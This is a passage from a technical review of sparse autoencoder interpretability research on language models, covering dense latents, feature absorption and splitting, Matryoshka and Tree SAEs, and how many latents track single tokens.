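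Very little of the evidence concerns abstract concepts. The 11 best context-binding pairs contain 22 latents across five layers. The other classes cover position, grammar, spelling, the model's confidence and a direction of high variance. Some of these are abstract in the sense that they depend on context and apply to many different words. For example, a model's uncertainty can be high in a recipe or a legal document, but it is a property of the model's prediction rather than of the text's meaning.

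The context-binding pairs are still important because they are both frequent and related to meaning. In each pair in the steering plot, at least one latent is active on more than 20% of tokens. If a pair represents a general property of passages, it is a common abstract feature, but if it is a slot, it is a common function that helps the model handle concepts that may themselves be rare.

The unexplained latents could change this account. If few latents belong to both classes, nullspace and alphabet latents cover about 60% of the dense latents at layer 25. Sun and colleagues explain less than half of the dense latents overall, so coverage must be lower on average in the other layers. More abstract latents seem most likely in the middle layers. The only automated test for them requires a latent to have an opposite partner and to cause visible changes in short continuations, so a latent for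 sarcasm or fiction might fail it.

*High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, an earlier workshop abstract, also reported dense latents for large blocks of text, topic sentences and numeric data, but described these interpretations as preliminary. The later study has no separate class for numeric data. All six of its classes come from SAEs with a single width and sparsity setting per layer, so other SAEs might divide the same dense subspace into latents that are easier or harder to name.

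### The densest features in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Brian Chen and Joshua Batson found a similar mixture in a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a different tool. Their note "Interpretable dense features", in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), examines the ten latents that were active most often in a transcoder trained on the model. The transcoder had 30 million latents, each of which could help predict the outputs of several layers.

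Chen and Batson found plausible interpretations for six of the ten. Many of the latents concern syntax or the way text is divided into tokens, including latents for line breaks, commas, places where a sentence or clause could end, and places where a sentence is unlikely to end. The densest latent responds to content words. Chen and Batson compare it to latents for "phrase-level semantics" in the earlier work on dense SAE latents, but find no clear counterparts for the others.

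This is further evidence that frequent latents can have clear meanings, but not that abstract concepts are common. The sample has only ten latents, and ranking by frequency favours properties that apply to almost any text, such as punctuation. A latent for fiction or persuasion could be active on several percent of tokens and still rank far below the top ten. Anthropic also describes the results as preliminary.

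The transcoder's dense latents do not form antipodal pairs, although Sun and colleagues and *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents* (Stolfo, Wu and Sachan, 2025) both reported such pairs in SAEs. The latents most likely to form a pair were those for places where a sentence could and couldn't end, because their meanings are nearly opposite. But the cosine between their decoder directions was only −0.14, and an exact pair would have a cosine of −1. The latents for content words, line breaks and commas had fairly similar directions, with cosines of about 0.5.

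The difference arises because an SAE uses a pair to reconstruct a line in the activations, while a transcoder's decoder represents what a part of the model adds to the residual stream. High and low values of the same quantity can lead the model to do different things that need not be opposites. The absence of pairs in Claude 3.5 Haiku is therefore no evidence that its activations lack the lines found in Gemma 2 2B.

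Chen and Batson were surprised that any interpretable dense latents remained in a transcoder with 30 million latents. With that many available, they expected training to split a latent for commas into many rarer ones, each for commas in a particular context. Because this did not happen, they suspect that all ten dense latents have an interpretable role. They also suggest that the four they couldn't interpret may be parts of a larger subspace that can be interpreted only as a whole.

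## How sparsity breaks common concepts into rarer ones

Chen and Batson expected a transcoder with 30 million latents to split its comma latent, because narrow latents often satisfy a sparsity constraint better than general ones. A general property and a specific one frequently apply to the same token, and an SAE can activate one latent instead of two if that latent covers both. The general property is then split across many latents, each much rarer than the property. Toy models show this effect, and experiments on spelling confirm it in real language models. An SAE can therefore make a common concept look rare, but this doesn't show that any particular abstract concept is common.

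### Colours and shapes

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, illustrate the problem with coloured shapes. Suppose every input is a red, green or blue circle, square or triangle, and all nine combinations are equally common. The model represents each input by adding a direction for its colour to a direction for its shape. An SAE can reconstruct these activations perfectly in two ways:

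| | One latent per colour and per shape | One latent per combination |
|---|---|---|
| Latents needed | 6 | 9 |
| Latents active on each input | 2 | 1 |
| Activation frequency of each latent | 1/3 | 1/9 |
| L0 penalty per input | 2λ | λ |
| L1 penalty per input | 2λ | 1.41λ |

The L1 row assumes that the colour and shape directions are perpendicular and that all directions, including the decoder's, have length 1. The sum of a colour and a shape then has length √2, so a combination latent needs a value of 1.41. The reconstruction error is zero either way, so only the sparsity term matters, and both penalties are lower for the nine combinations.

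The SAE with nine latents has none for "blue". Blue is present on a third of inputs, but each latent that involves it is active on a ninth. Nothing in the list of latents connects "blue square" with "blue circle". If the training data contained no blue triangles, the SAE would have no latent for them, even though the model could represent one by adding two directions it already has.

An SAE's width limits how many combinations of properties can have their own latents. Four properties with ten possible values each need 40 latents if each value has its own, but 10,000 if each combination does. In *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* (2024), Demian Till argued that an SAE too narrow for all the combinations can still have latents for the most common ones, and that some less common features might then get none. In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (2024),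 Anders, Neo and colleagues tested the idea on very small networks and found latents for combinations. Such tests depend on what counts as a true feature, because two properties that always occur together could be considered a single feature.

### When one concept implies another

Colour and shape are independent, but some concepts imply others, as being a dog implies being an animal. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) proved that an SAE can lower its sparsity loss in such cases by switching off the general latent (animal) whenever the specific one (dog) is active, and named this effect absorption.

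Let g be the direction of the general feature and s that of the specific one, both of length 1 and perpendicular to each other. Both features are present on a share p of inputs, and the general one is present alone on a share q. The number δ, between 0 and 1, sets the degree of absorption:

| Latent | Encoder direction | Decoder direction | Value if only g is present | Value if both are present |
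|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | g − δs | g | 1 | 1 − δ |
| Specific | s | s + δg | 0 | 1 |

When both features are present, the SAE computes

(1 − δ)g + (s + δg) = g + s

so the reconstruction is perfect for every δ. The average total activity is

p(2 − δ) + q

which is lowest at δ = 1, where the general latent is completely off on every input that contains the specific feature. In this proof, the specific latent's decoder direction becomes longer as δ grows. Many SAEs keep these directions at length 1, but absorption still pays, because the total activity on an input with both features falls from 2 to 1.41.

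Under full absorption, the general latent stops activating on inputs that contain the specific feature, so its activation frequency falls from p + q to q. In Chanin and colleagues' toy data, the general feature is present on 25% of inputs and the specific one on 5%, so the general latent would be active on only 20%. The loss can be far greater with many specific latents. If a property is present on 20% of tokens and specific latents replace the general one on 95% of those tokens, the general latent will be active on 1% of all tokens. Its strongest examples will still show the property, because the missing cases don't appear among them.

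The toy SAE had four latents for four features, and it recovered all of them when the features were independent. When a specific feature occurred only with a general one, the SAE learned the absorbed solution for that pair but still recovered the other two features correctly. Even when the specific feature came with the general one only 95% of the time, the general latent's value fell to 0.67 on inputs with both.

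Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in a TopK SAE with k = 2, trained on 12 features. But the frequencies they give imply that inputs contain 2.14 features on average, slightly more than the two latents the SAE can activate. A shortage of active latents can itself cause mixing, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of nesting.

### First letters in real language models

To find missing activations in a real model, researchers need to know when a latent should be active. Chanin and colleagues used latents for the first letter of a token, a property that is far less abstract than the concepts at issue here but can be known with certainty.

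"A is for Absorption" gave Gemma 2 2B prompts such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and asked it for the first letter of another token. For each letter, the paper trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the answer from the model's activations, and compared it with the most similar latent in Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents. No SAE matched the probes. When L0 (the average number of latents active per token) was low, the latents were usually right when active but missed many cases, while at high L0 they found more cases but were wrong more often.

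At layer 3, latent 6510 looks like a good detector of tokens that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. But it is inactive on "short", although the model can spell that word. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", is active instead. Its direction is only about a fifth as similar to the "starts with S" probe as latent 6510's, but it activates about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of "starts with S" to the reconstruction.

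Chanin and colleagues then set each latent to zero and measured the model's preference for the correct letter. For the word "short", only latent 1085 had a large effect. The effect disappeared when they removed the part of the latent's direction that matched the probe before zeroing the latent. The model was therefore using first-letter information that the SAE had placed in a latent for a single word.

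The absorption rate is the fraction of the probe's correct cases in which every latent for the letter is off and one other latent, which points partly along the probe, clearly has the largest effect on the answer. The rate rises as SAEs get wider or sparser, and it varies widely between letters. Absorption also appeared in SAEs for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The measure probably underestimates absorption, since it misses cases where the main latent is only weakened or where several latents share the absorbed direction. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then attention has moved the letter information to another token.

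In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs of several widths on a small language model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 latents had one that was active on female words, including "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent was no longer active on "Lily", which had its own latent.

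Absorption could also affect a latent for fiction if the SAE had narrower latents for things found almost only in stories, such as "she whispered" after a line of dialogue. But the examples from real models all involve individual words, so it is unclear how often absorption affects concepts that depend on a longer context.

### Splitting in wider SAEs

Wider SAEs also have more feature splitting. For example, Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, that split into three in a larger SAE: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded text. In a Gemma Scope SAE, Chanin and colleagues found separate latents for tokens starting with "L" and with "l".

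They consider splitting less harmful than absorption because the pieces are easy to find. For the letter L, a classifier using two latents had an F1 score about 0.08 higher than one using a single latent, while each further latent added less than 0.01. But splitting still changes the histogram. If a latent splits into n equally common pieces that are never active together, each piece has 1/n of the original frequency.

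Wider SAEs have more rare latents partly because they capture rare things that smaller SAEs miss, not only because they split common ones. Leask and colleagues tested for this by inserting latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones, a method they call SAE stitching. A new latent that improves the reconstruction adds information the smaller SAE was missing, while one that makes it worse repeats information the smaller SAE already covered, which is then counted twice. When they compared two SAEs for GPT-2 small, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the larger one, including a latent for "make sure", had no close counterpart among the 768 in the smaller.

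Other latents closely resembled several latents in the smaller SAE at once, as "blue square" would resemble both "blue" and "square". To break such latents apart, Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE, an SAE whose training data are the decoder directions of another SAE. They used the directions of 49,152 latents and gave the meta-SAE 2,304 meta-latents, of which about four were active for each direction. These are some of the results:

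| Latent | Some of its parts |
|---|---|
| Albert Einstein | scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, words starting with E |
| Rugby | sports, sports leagues, Ireland, words starting with R |
| Android | mobile phones, operating systems, Californian cities |

Given descriptions of a latent's parts (its meta-latents), GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents, which suggests that many latents in wide SAEs are combinations of the more general parts that narrow SAEs find.

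A rough calculation shows how much this could lower frequencies. If each of 49,152 latents has four parts, each meta-latent is part of about 85 latents on average. In an SAE of this width with an L0 of 40, the average latent would be active on 0.08% of tokens. An average part could then be present on up to 7% of tokens, and on fewer if active latents often share parts.

However, the meta-SAE explains only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. It also relies on a sparsity prior, so the parts it finds may be no closer to the model's own features than the latents it divides. "Californian cities" is a strange component for an Android latent, and may reflect where technology companies are rather than how the model represents Android.

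### When L0 is too low or too high

An SAE can also mix features that are neither nested nor always combined. Suppose feature A is active 60% of the time that feature B is, but the SAE can activate only B's latent. Leaving A out gives an average squared error of 0.6. Adding 0.6 times A's direction to B's latent lowers the error to 0.24, even though the reconstruction then contains some of A when A is absent.

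In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained SAEs on data with five perpendicular features, each active on 40% of inputs. The true L0, the average number of features present, was therefore 2. One feature tended to occur with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five features. Another SAE started from this correct solution but had an L0 of 1.8, and training moved it away, so that the latents for the other four features each took on some of the first feature's direction. When the first feature instead tended to be absent while the others were present, those latents took on a negative amount of its direction.

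A larger toy model had 50 features with frequencies from 5% to about 35%, and a true L0 of 11:

| L0 of the SAE | What it learned |
|---|---|
| 5 | every latent mixed features, and the latents for frequent features were worst |
| 11 | the correct features |
| 18 | many correct latents, but also mixtures |

With five latents active on average (an L0 of 5), the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, while an SAE with the correct directions and the same L0 had an error of 4.88. Good reconstruction can therefore be a sign that an SAE has combined features. This weakens the case for trusting the frequencies in JumpReLU SAEs over those in Gated SAEs just because JumpReLU SAEs reconstruct activations better.

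In a real model, nobody knows the true L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso look for signs of mixing in the decoder instead. If each latent represents one feature, most latents have nothing to do with a given token, and the activation should extend very little along their directions. A latent that contains pieces of many features will overlap with far more activations. Their test works as follows:

1. They measure how far each activation in a batch of b extends along every decoder direction.
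2. They sort all the results from highest to lowest.
3. They take the value at position n × b, where n is well above any plausible L0. A low value suggests little mixing.
4. They repeat this for SAEs with different L0s.

In the toy model, the value was lowest at the true L0. SAEs with 32,768 latents for Llama 3.2 1B gave a similar curve with a clear minimum, while the curve for layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B had a long, nearly flat stretch. For both models, the value rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. In a benchmark of more than 100 tasks, classifiers built from a few latents also did best at an L0 near 200. Many published SAEs have an L0 below 100.

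If 200 features are present on an average token and an SAE has an L0 of 50, its latents can represent only a quarter of feature occurrences separately. The SAE has to miss or merge the rest. The toy results suggest that this affects frequent features most.

But 200 is an estimate of a good L0, not a count of the model's features. At an L0 of 750, some latents in Gemma 2 2B seemed cleaner while others seemed more mixed, so one setting may not suit every latent. A very high L0 can also create dense latents itself, as Gao and colleagues found in GPT-2 small.

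### How rare features must be for exact recovery

The larger toy model had 100 dimensions for its 50 features, which were perpendicular and so did not interfere with each other. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when a model has more features than dimensions.

In one of their examples, three features share two dimensions. The first has a dimension to itself, while the second and third lie on one line and point in opposite directions:

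| Feature | True value | Value the SAE recovers |
|---|---|---|
| 1, with its own dimension | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2, sharing a line | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 3, sharing the same line | 0.8 | 0 |

The activation contains only the difference between features 2 and 3, so the SAE makes feature 2 too weak and misses feature 3. Cui and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, recovery becomes exact as the probability that any given feature is present approaches zero, because almost every input with any active feature then has just one, and no other feature interferes with it.

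This is a very strict condition. Cui and colleagues' synthetic data had 200 features in 20 dimensions. For 95% of inputs to contain at most one of 200 independent features, each feature could appear in only about 0.18% of inputs. An input would then contain about 0.36 features on average, whereas researchers usually give SAEs dozens of active latents per token. Cui and colleagues conclude that SAEs can only approximate a language model's features.

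The result is less discouraging for common concepts than it sounds. Feature 1 in the example would keep its correct value even if it were present on every input, because it has its own dimension. Elhage and colleagues' toy networks gave frequent features more space, so common features may suffer less interference than the theorem suggests, since it assumes equal frequencies. When two features on the same line are both present, the activation doesn't contain the information needed to separate them, so even a better SAE could not recover it from that activation. The proof also uses a simplified SAE without the constants or penalties that could help it ignore weak interference.

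Cui and colleagues' remedy weights some parts of the reconstruction error more heavily than others. For language models, they base the weights on how much each latent's value varies, citing earlier work that links high variation and rare activation to units with a single meaning. Weighting raised the average interpretability score on Pythia-160M by 3.8 percentage points. But the method partly assumes that meaningful units are rare, which is the question here, and interpretability scores tend to be higher for rare latents anyway.

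### Matryoshka and Tree SAEs

Matryoshka SAEs use nested groups of latents to keep general concepts from disappearing. Bussmann and colleagues add up the reconstruction errors of several groups:

loss = Σ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

Here x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents only, and the sum runs over several values of m. In the example of g and s, suppose the smallest group contains the general latent but not the specific one. On an input with both features, that group's error is 1 if the general latent is active and 2 if it is off. Switching off the general latent therefore raises the loss, even though the full SAE could still reconstruct the input perfectly.

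In toy data with nested features, an ordinary SAE's general latents switched off when the specific ones were active, while a Matryoshka SAE's general latents stayed on. On Gemma 2 2B, Matryoshka SAEs had less absorption and less overlap between latents, but reconstructed activations slightly worse.

How general the features in the smallest group must be depends on the group's size. A group of nine latents could still learn all nine coloured shapes, but a group of six would have to learn something more general. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that the method pushes early latents towards broad, frequent features, but does not guarantee that the same ones will reappear across training runs or sparsity levels. A small group also has to remove as much error as possible with few latents, so it might average many rare features into one frequent latent.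 High frequencies in a Matryoshka SAE are therefore not neutral evidence either. In Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind combined the Matryoshka loss with an opposing penalty on frequent latents.

*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds the hierarchy into the SAE. Each latent can have a parent, and its value becomes zero whenever the parent is inactive. This means "animal" must be active on every token where its child "dog" is active, so a parent is active at least as often as each of its children. The training loss also requires the upper levels of the tree to reconstruct the activation without the lower ones. During training, the method gives unused latents new parents.

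Cao and colleagues also show that two latents can satisfy this rule without being related. One dense latent was active on 20% of tokens and had no clear meaning, but many specific latents were active only when it was. Another latent, for words such as "today" and "morning", was weakly active on words like "Republican", which made a political latent look like its child. They therefore also require the parent to help represent the child's concept. To test this, they train a probe to predict the child's activity and check that both latents are among the five whose directions best match the probe's.

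On GPT-2 small, Tree SAEs with about 24,000 latents had far more parent–child pairs that passed both tests than TopK or Matryoshka SAEs. They matched Matryoshka SAEs on absorption and reconstructed activations better. The matching pursuit SAE had the best reconstruction but more absorption than ordinary TopK SAEs. This again shows that an SAE can reconstruct activations accurately without keeping general concepts intact. Tree SAEs still have many unused latents, and some of their parent–child pairs fail the test for a shared concept.

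Both designs look for general concepts one token at a time. Temporal SAEs instead use the fact that some concepts persist across neighbouring tokens.

### How far the argument goes

Very different models can produce the same set of rare latents. Nine latents for three shapes in three colours could come from a model with separate features for colour and shape, or from one that stores nine unrelated objects. The latents' directions can help distinguish these cases. If each direction is the sum of a colour and a shape, the nine span only five dimensions, while nine unrelated directions would normally span nine. A meta-SAE exploits this regularity. But shared directions don't prove that the model uses "blue" as a concept, so Chanin and colleagues' experiments on the word "short" are stronger evidence.

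The pressure towards narrow latents also has limits. Dense latents persist in SAEs with tens of thousands of latents, and general latents for commas and line breaks persist in the transcoder with 30 million. If sparsity always broke up common concepts, these should have been among the first to disappear. A common abstract concept could survive in the same way, so its absence from the list of latents might mean that the model doesn't represent it, or that it isn't common.

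To find out, researchers need to measure how common the concept is without relying on the SAE. For first letters, they can use the spelling of each token. For fiction or sarcasm, people would have to label the text, and researchers would then have to check that the model uses what a probe finds. Absorption could stop a latent for either concept from firing on most occurrences, but undoing absorption can't make the latent more common than the concept itself.

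## How many latents follow a single token, and where they lie

If an SAE favours narrow latents, most of them might stand for individual tokens. Estimates of how far this has happened vary widely. In the SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, one method finds only one latent that follows a single word, while another finds that 76% of the latents can become active when the model reads one token on its own. The first method misses many latents that clearly follow one word, and the second includes latents that also respond to much else.

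### A strict test

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, analysed 3.9 million latents from SAEs for six models, the smallest being GPT-2 small and the largest Gemma 2 9B. They looked at the 20 tokens on which each latent is most active and set three conditions for a single-token latent:

- The gap ratio, (v₁ − v₂)/v₁, is at least 0.3, where v₁ and v₂ are the two highest activations. The runner-up is then at most 70% as high as the top one.
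- The lexical purity is at least 0.6, so at least 12 of the 20 tokens are the same word, ignoring capital letters and some endings.
- The top token is a complete word rather than a fragment.

One latent that passes responds to "triangle", "triangles" and "triangular", and another to "Manhattan" in upper and lower case. The number that pass in GPT-2 small depends heavily on the conditions:

| Gap ratio | Purity | Complete words only | Latents in all 12 layers | Published share | Share of all latents |
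|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | no | 7,171 | 29.2% | 2.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | no | 4,227 | 17.2% | 1.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | yes | 364 | 1.48% | 0.12% |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | yes | 148 | 0.60% | 0.05% |

Each published share is the count for all 12 layers divided by the 24,576 latents in one layer. The last column shows the same count divided by the 294,912 latents in all 12 layers.

The two middle rows differ only in the complete-word rule, which removes 3,863 of 4,227 latents. One token still dominates each removed latent, even if it is only part of a word, so these latents should count as evidence for the criticism that SAEs mostly find tokens. The gap ratio also excludes obvious cases. A latent that is equally active on "park" and "Park" has a gap ratio of 0 and fails, however closely it follows the word.

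Latents that pass the strict test account for very little of an SAE's activity. Cho and colleagues list eight examples, with a "sparsity" (apparently the activation frequency) of 0.009% to 0.024%. If these are typical, all 364 such latents together add an average of about 0.06 active latents per token, summed over the 12 layers.

### Which layers they are in

In GPT-2 small, 331 of the 364 latents (91%) are in layer 0. Layer 1 has 17, and no later layer has more than four. Cho and colleagues' explanation is that an activation contains little besides the token itself until attention brings in information from other tokens.

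For most other models, the layer counts come from a different test, which compares a latent's decoder direction with the vectors that the model uses for the tokens in its vocabulary. A latent passes if its best match has a cosine above 0.2 and stands out from the second-best match more than in 99% of the latents in that layer. The results differ between models and between SAEs for the same model:

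| Model and SAEs | Latents that pass | Distribution over the layers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, Gemma Scope | 2,626 | between 51 (layer 19) and 157 (layer 2) |
| Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK | 4,574 | between 64 (layer 1) and 322 (layer 6) |
| Gemma 3 1B, BatchTopK | 2,265 | 236 in layer 0, 25 in layer 5, 166 in layer 23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Llama Scope | 2,872 | 60% in the first six of 32 layers |

(BatchTopK is a version of TopK that limits the number of active latents per batch instead of per token.)

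This test can accept at most 1% of a layer's latents. A Gemma Scope layer with 157 accepted latents is close to its limit of about 163, and the true number could be far higher. The even spread in Gemma 2 2B is therefore weak evidence that its single-token latents are not concentrated in early layers. The limit also affects a comparison of eight SAE designs at layer 12 of that model. The test accepted between 0.92% and 0.99% of the latents in six of them, which Cho and colleagues read as a sign that the activation function matters little there. But almost any design with many token-like latents would have had a share near 1%.

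*ScopeSAE* (2026) uses a method that picks the layer most useful for prediction at each token. For latents that track tokens or syntax, or look like noise, it picked a deep layer 40.1% of the time. But the layer most useful for prediction need not be the one that encodes the token most strongly.

### Model size and SAE family

Cho and colleagues report that the share of single-token latents falls from 1.48% in GPT-2 small to 0.47% in Gemma 2 2B and 0.14% in Gemma 2 9B. They stress that three points cannot establish a trend. The SAEs also become narrower relative to the models, with the ratio of latents to model dimensions falling from 32 to about seven and then about five. In GPT-2 small, reducing this ratio from 32 to four lowered the share from 1.48% to 0.8%, so width could explain part of the decline.

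The count also depends on the test. The published share for layer 0 of Gemma 2 9B is 0.01%, or one or two latents, but 76 latents in that layer pass the decoder test. Across all layers, 0.62% of latents pass the decoder test in Gemma 2 2B and 0.55% in Gemma 2 9B. The share is only slightly lower in the larger model, although the 1% limit would hide a large decline.

The activation test shows an even larger difference between SAE families, most of which comes from the test itself. By this test, single-token latents are 46 times as common in the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 9B as in the Llama Scope SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, where almost none pass. Cho and colleagues attribute the near-absence to replacing Llama Scope's TopK rule with fixed thresholds after training, which changes the activations. The decoder test finds 2,872 candidates in the Llama Scope SAEs, and every one was active on its token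 at least once in 4,096 passages.

Setting these latents to zero shows a more reliable difference between SAEs. In 178 of 208 layers, removing a single-token latent lowered the model's score for its token significantly more than removing comparison latents did. But with Llama Scope, the token's rank at that layer stayed within twice its value before the removal in 96–98% of cases, compared with 62–71% for Gemma Scope on the Gemma 2 models. SAEs may therefore differ in whether a single latent holds most of a word's information.

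### Which words get a latent

Among the single-token latents in layer 0 of GPT-2 small, 66.5% follow tokens ranked between 1,000 and 10,000 by frequency, and only 5.7% follow one of the 1,000 most common tokens. Of the other latents' top tokens, 26.7% rank between 1,000 and 10,000. Cho and colleagues suggest that words in this middle range are common enough to warrant their own latent, whereas the meaning of very common words depends more on context.

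A result from Claude 3 Sonnet supports the claim about rare words. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) found that an SAE is more likely than not to have a latent for a given city, animal, food or chemical element once the word's share of the text reaches slightly less than one divided by the number of latents in use. If the same rule held for GPT-2 small, a word would need to make up roughly one token in 25,000 to reach that threshold. The "triangle" latent is active more often than that, on about one token in 11,000.

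The gap test could partly explain the shortage of very common words. Bricken and colleagues found many latents for "the", and each is probably about equally active on many occurrences of the word, so it would fail the test.

### What a lone token can activate

In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) tested whether a single token is enough to activate a latent. They gave GPT-2 small every token in its vocabulary, one at a time, preceded only by the start-of-text marker. At layer 8, 76% of the latents activated on at least one token. They estimate that 35–45% of latents mainly reconstruct common single tokens, and that almost 70% reconstruct common pairs.

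They give two reasons. First, an activation depends largely on the last few tokens, even deep in the model. When they removed everything before the last three tokens, the activations in GPT-2 small usually stayed similar. Second, some short sequences occur over a million times more often than others in the training text. An SAE lowers its total error most by reconstructing these common sequences well, and its error was lower for more frequent tokens.

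In later layers, attention has combined information from several tokens, so latents for pairs of tokens become more common, which matters for words that the model splits into pieces. Some latents need still more context. A minority at layer 8 did not respond to any of the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens, and Dooms and Wilhelm found the behaviour of these latents more semantically interesting.

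### Why the two figures are so far apart

A latent that a single token can activate may also activate on other tokens. A latent for months would activate on "January" or "October" without any context, but no single month would dominate its strongest activations. A latent for legal text might activate on "plaintiff" without context and also stay active throughout a court ruling. Both would be among the 76% but would fail the strict test.

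A latent can also easily pass the lone-token test by accident, because it needs to respond to only one of the 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary. If each token had an independent chance of one in 35,000 of activating a given latent, 76% of latents would respond to at least one token. A lone token is also always at the start of its text, so a latent that responds to early positions, like those Gao and colleagues found at the same layer, could respond to every token in the vocabulary.

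A latent that a token activates on its own does not always activate when that token appears in a sentence. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) added adjectives before nouns and found that in deeper layers, about half of the noun's latents were lost. Conversely, *From Input to Output* (2026) describes a latent that no token activated in a scan of the vocabulary, but that became active when "Despite" was added as context. The 24% can therefore include latents that need only a short phrase.

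But Cho and colleagues' test is far too strict to settle how many latents follow a single token. At layer 8, it accepts one latent out of 24,576, whereas Dooms and Wilhelm labelled the first 21 by hand and described nine as following a single token. Six of these nine follow complete words, such as "told", "example" and "recipe". A sample of 21 is too small to establish the true share, but it makes the estimate of 35–45% much more plausible than a share near zero.

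### Giving the SAE a table of tokens

Dooms and Wilhelm's remedy is to let the SAE look up the current token instead of spending latents on it. They add a vector w(t) to the reconstruction, with one learned vector for each token t in the vocabulary:

x̂ = Dz + c + w(t)

Each vector starts as the activation the model produces for that token alone. The encoder does not change, so the latents only have to account for what the context adds.

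At layer 8 of GPT-2 small, these SAEs reconstructed activations as well as ordinary ones with about 25% fewer active latents. In a test that counted only strong activations, lone tokens activated fewer than 5% of the SAEs' latents. The table also helped in the larger Pythia-1.4B, although Dooms and Wilhelm trained those SAEs only briefly.

They also rated 20 latents from each of several SAEs, without knowing which SAE they came from, on a scale from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (deep meaning). The average rose from 1.7 to 3.0 for TopK SAEs, a result they call preliminary. Many of the new latents still follow short phrases, and only one of the first 25 listed, a latent for film plots, is labeled "overall thematic".

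The improvement shows that token latents had been taking up room that other latents could use. Dooms and Wilhelm do not report activation frequencies for the newly found concepts, so the result does not show how common those concepts are.

### Abstractness, frequency and depth

A search found no study that scores many latents for abstractness and plots the scores against both activation frequency and layer, which would be the most direct evidence. A latent that follows a single token cannot be active more often than that token appears, and no token makes up 10% of ordinary English text. Dense latents therefore cannot be single-token latents, though some follow large groups of tokens, such as content words.

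Two studies measure something close to abstractness at different depths. Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, estimate how much context a latent uses. For each of its strongest activations, they calculate how much a small change to each of the last 128 tokens would affect it. They scale these influences so that they add up to 1 and compute their entropy:

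H = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

If n tokens have equal influence, H is log₂ n. In Gemma 2 2B, a latent for the name "Robert" scored 0.98 bits, equivalent to about two tokens, and one for expressions of uncertainty scored about 5 bits, equivalent to 32. Another latent, described as "conditional language indicating possibility or potential outcomes", had almost the same description as the uncertainty latent but scored 1.44 bits, equivalent to fewer than three tokens. A description can therefore suggest that a latent depends on a whole passage when it depends on a few words.

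Scores rose over the first half of the layers and then levelled off, in several models and on encyclopedia text, mathematics problems and code. But the score for the whole residual stream followed much the same curve, so some of the rise may occur because every direction in a later layer contains more context, whatever it represents. A latent can also use more context without having an abstract meaning, and the score correlated only weakly (0.27) with whether a latent stays active when the text is paraphrased.

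*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler measure, the variety of tokens among a latent's strongest activations. This variety increased with depth in trained Pythia models. It stayed low in models with random weights because many latents followed one or a few tokens, yet these latents' automated interpretability scores were often similar to those from the trained models. Variety is also an imperfect measure of abstractness, since it was highest when the researchers replaced every token's input with fresh random noise, which left nothing meaningful to find.

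Evidence on frequency is more indirect. Gerasimov and colleagues found that stable latents in GPT-2 are active more often than unstable ones, and they also compared the latents' written descriptions. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of descriptions of unstable latents and 11.3% of descriptions of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% and 32.0%. So in that SAE, the latents most closely tied to spelling tend to be rarer. But they grouped latents by stability, not abstractness, and a latent for the phrase "no longer" is hardly abstract.

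*ContextBench* (2025) comes close to combining the measures. It sorts 205 latents by activation frequency, by the diversity of the text that activates them, and by how local their triggers are. But these latents were picked by hand for a benchmark, so the group sizes can't be used to infer how the properties are related. The set also excludes every latent active on more than 2% of tokens.

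## Testing SAE latents for reasoning and harmful intent

Researchers have tested whether SAE latents represent reasoning and harmful intent by checking whether the latents still track these concepts when the wording changes. None of the candidate latents for reasoning passed, and a simple linear probe detected harmful intent better than any latent did. A latent can fail such a test because the concept varies over many directions, whether the concept is rare or common.

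### A fixed cue and everything that varies

Some language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and these reasoning traces often contain words like "wait", "but" and "let". Researchers often look for reasoning latents by comparing traces with other text and picking the latents whose activity differs most. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* that sparsity makes this method likely to pick latents that respond to these words instead of to reasoning.

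They model an activation from a reasoning trace as

h = a·v₁ + b·g

Here v₁ is the direction of a fixed cue such as "wait", and a is its strength. The vector g represents everything that varies between traces, such as phrasing and the order of the steps. It has components along n other directions, all perpendicular, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/n. The varied part b·g therefore has an average squared length of b², however large n is.

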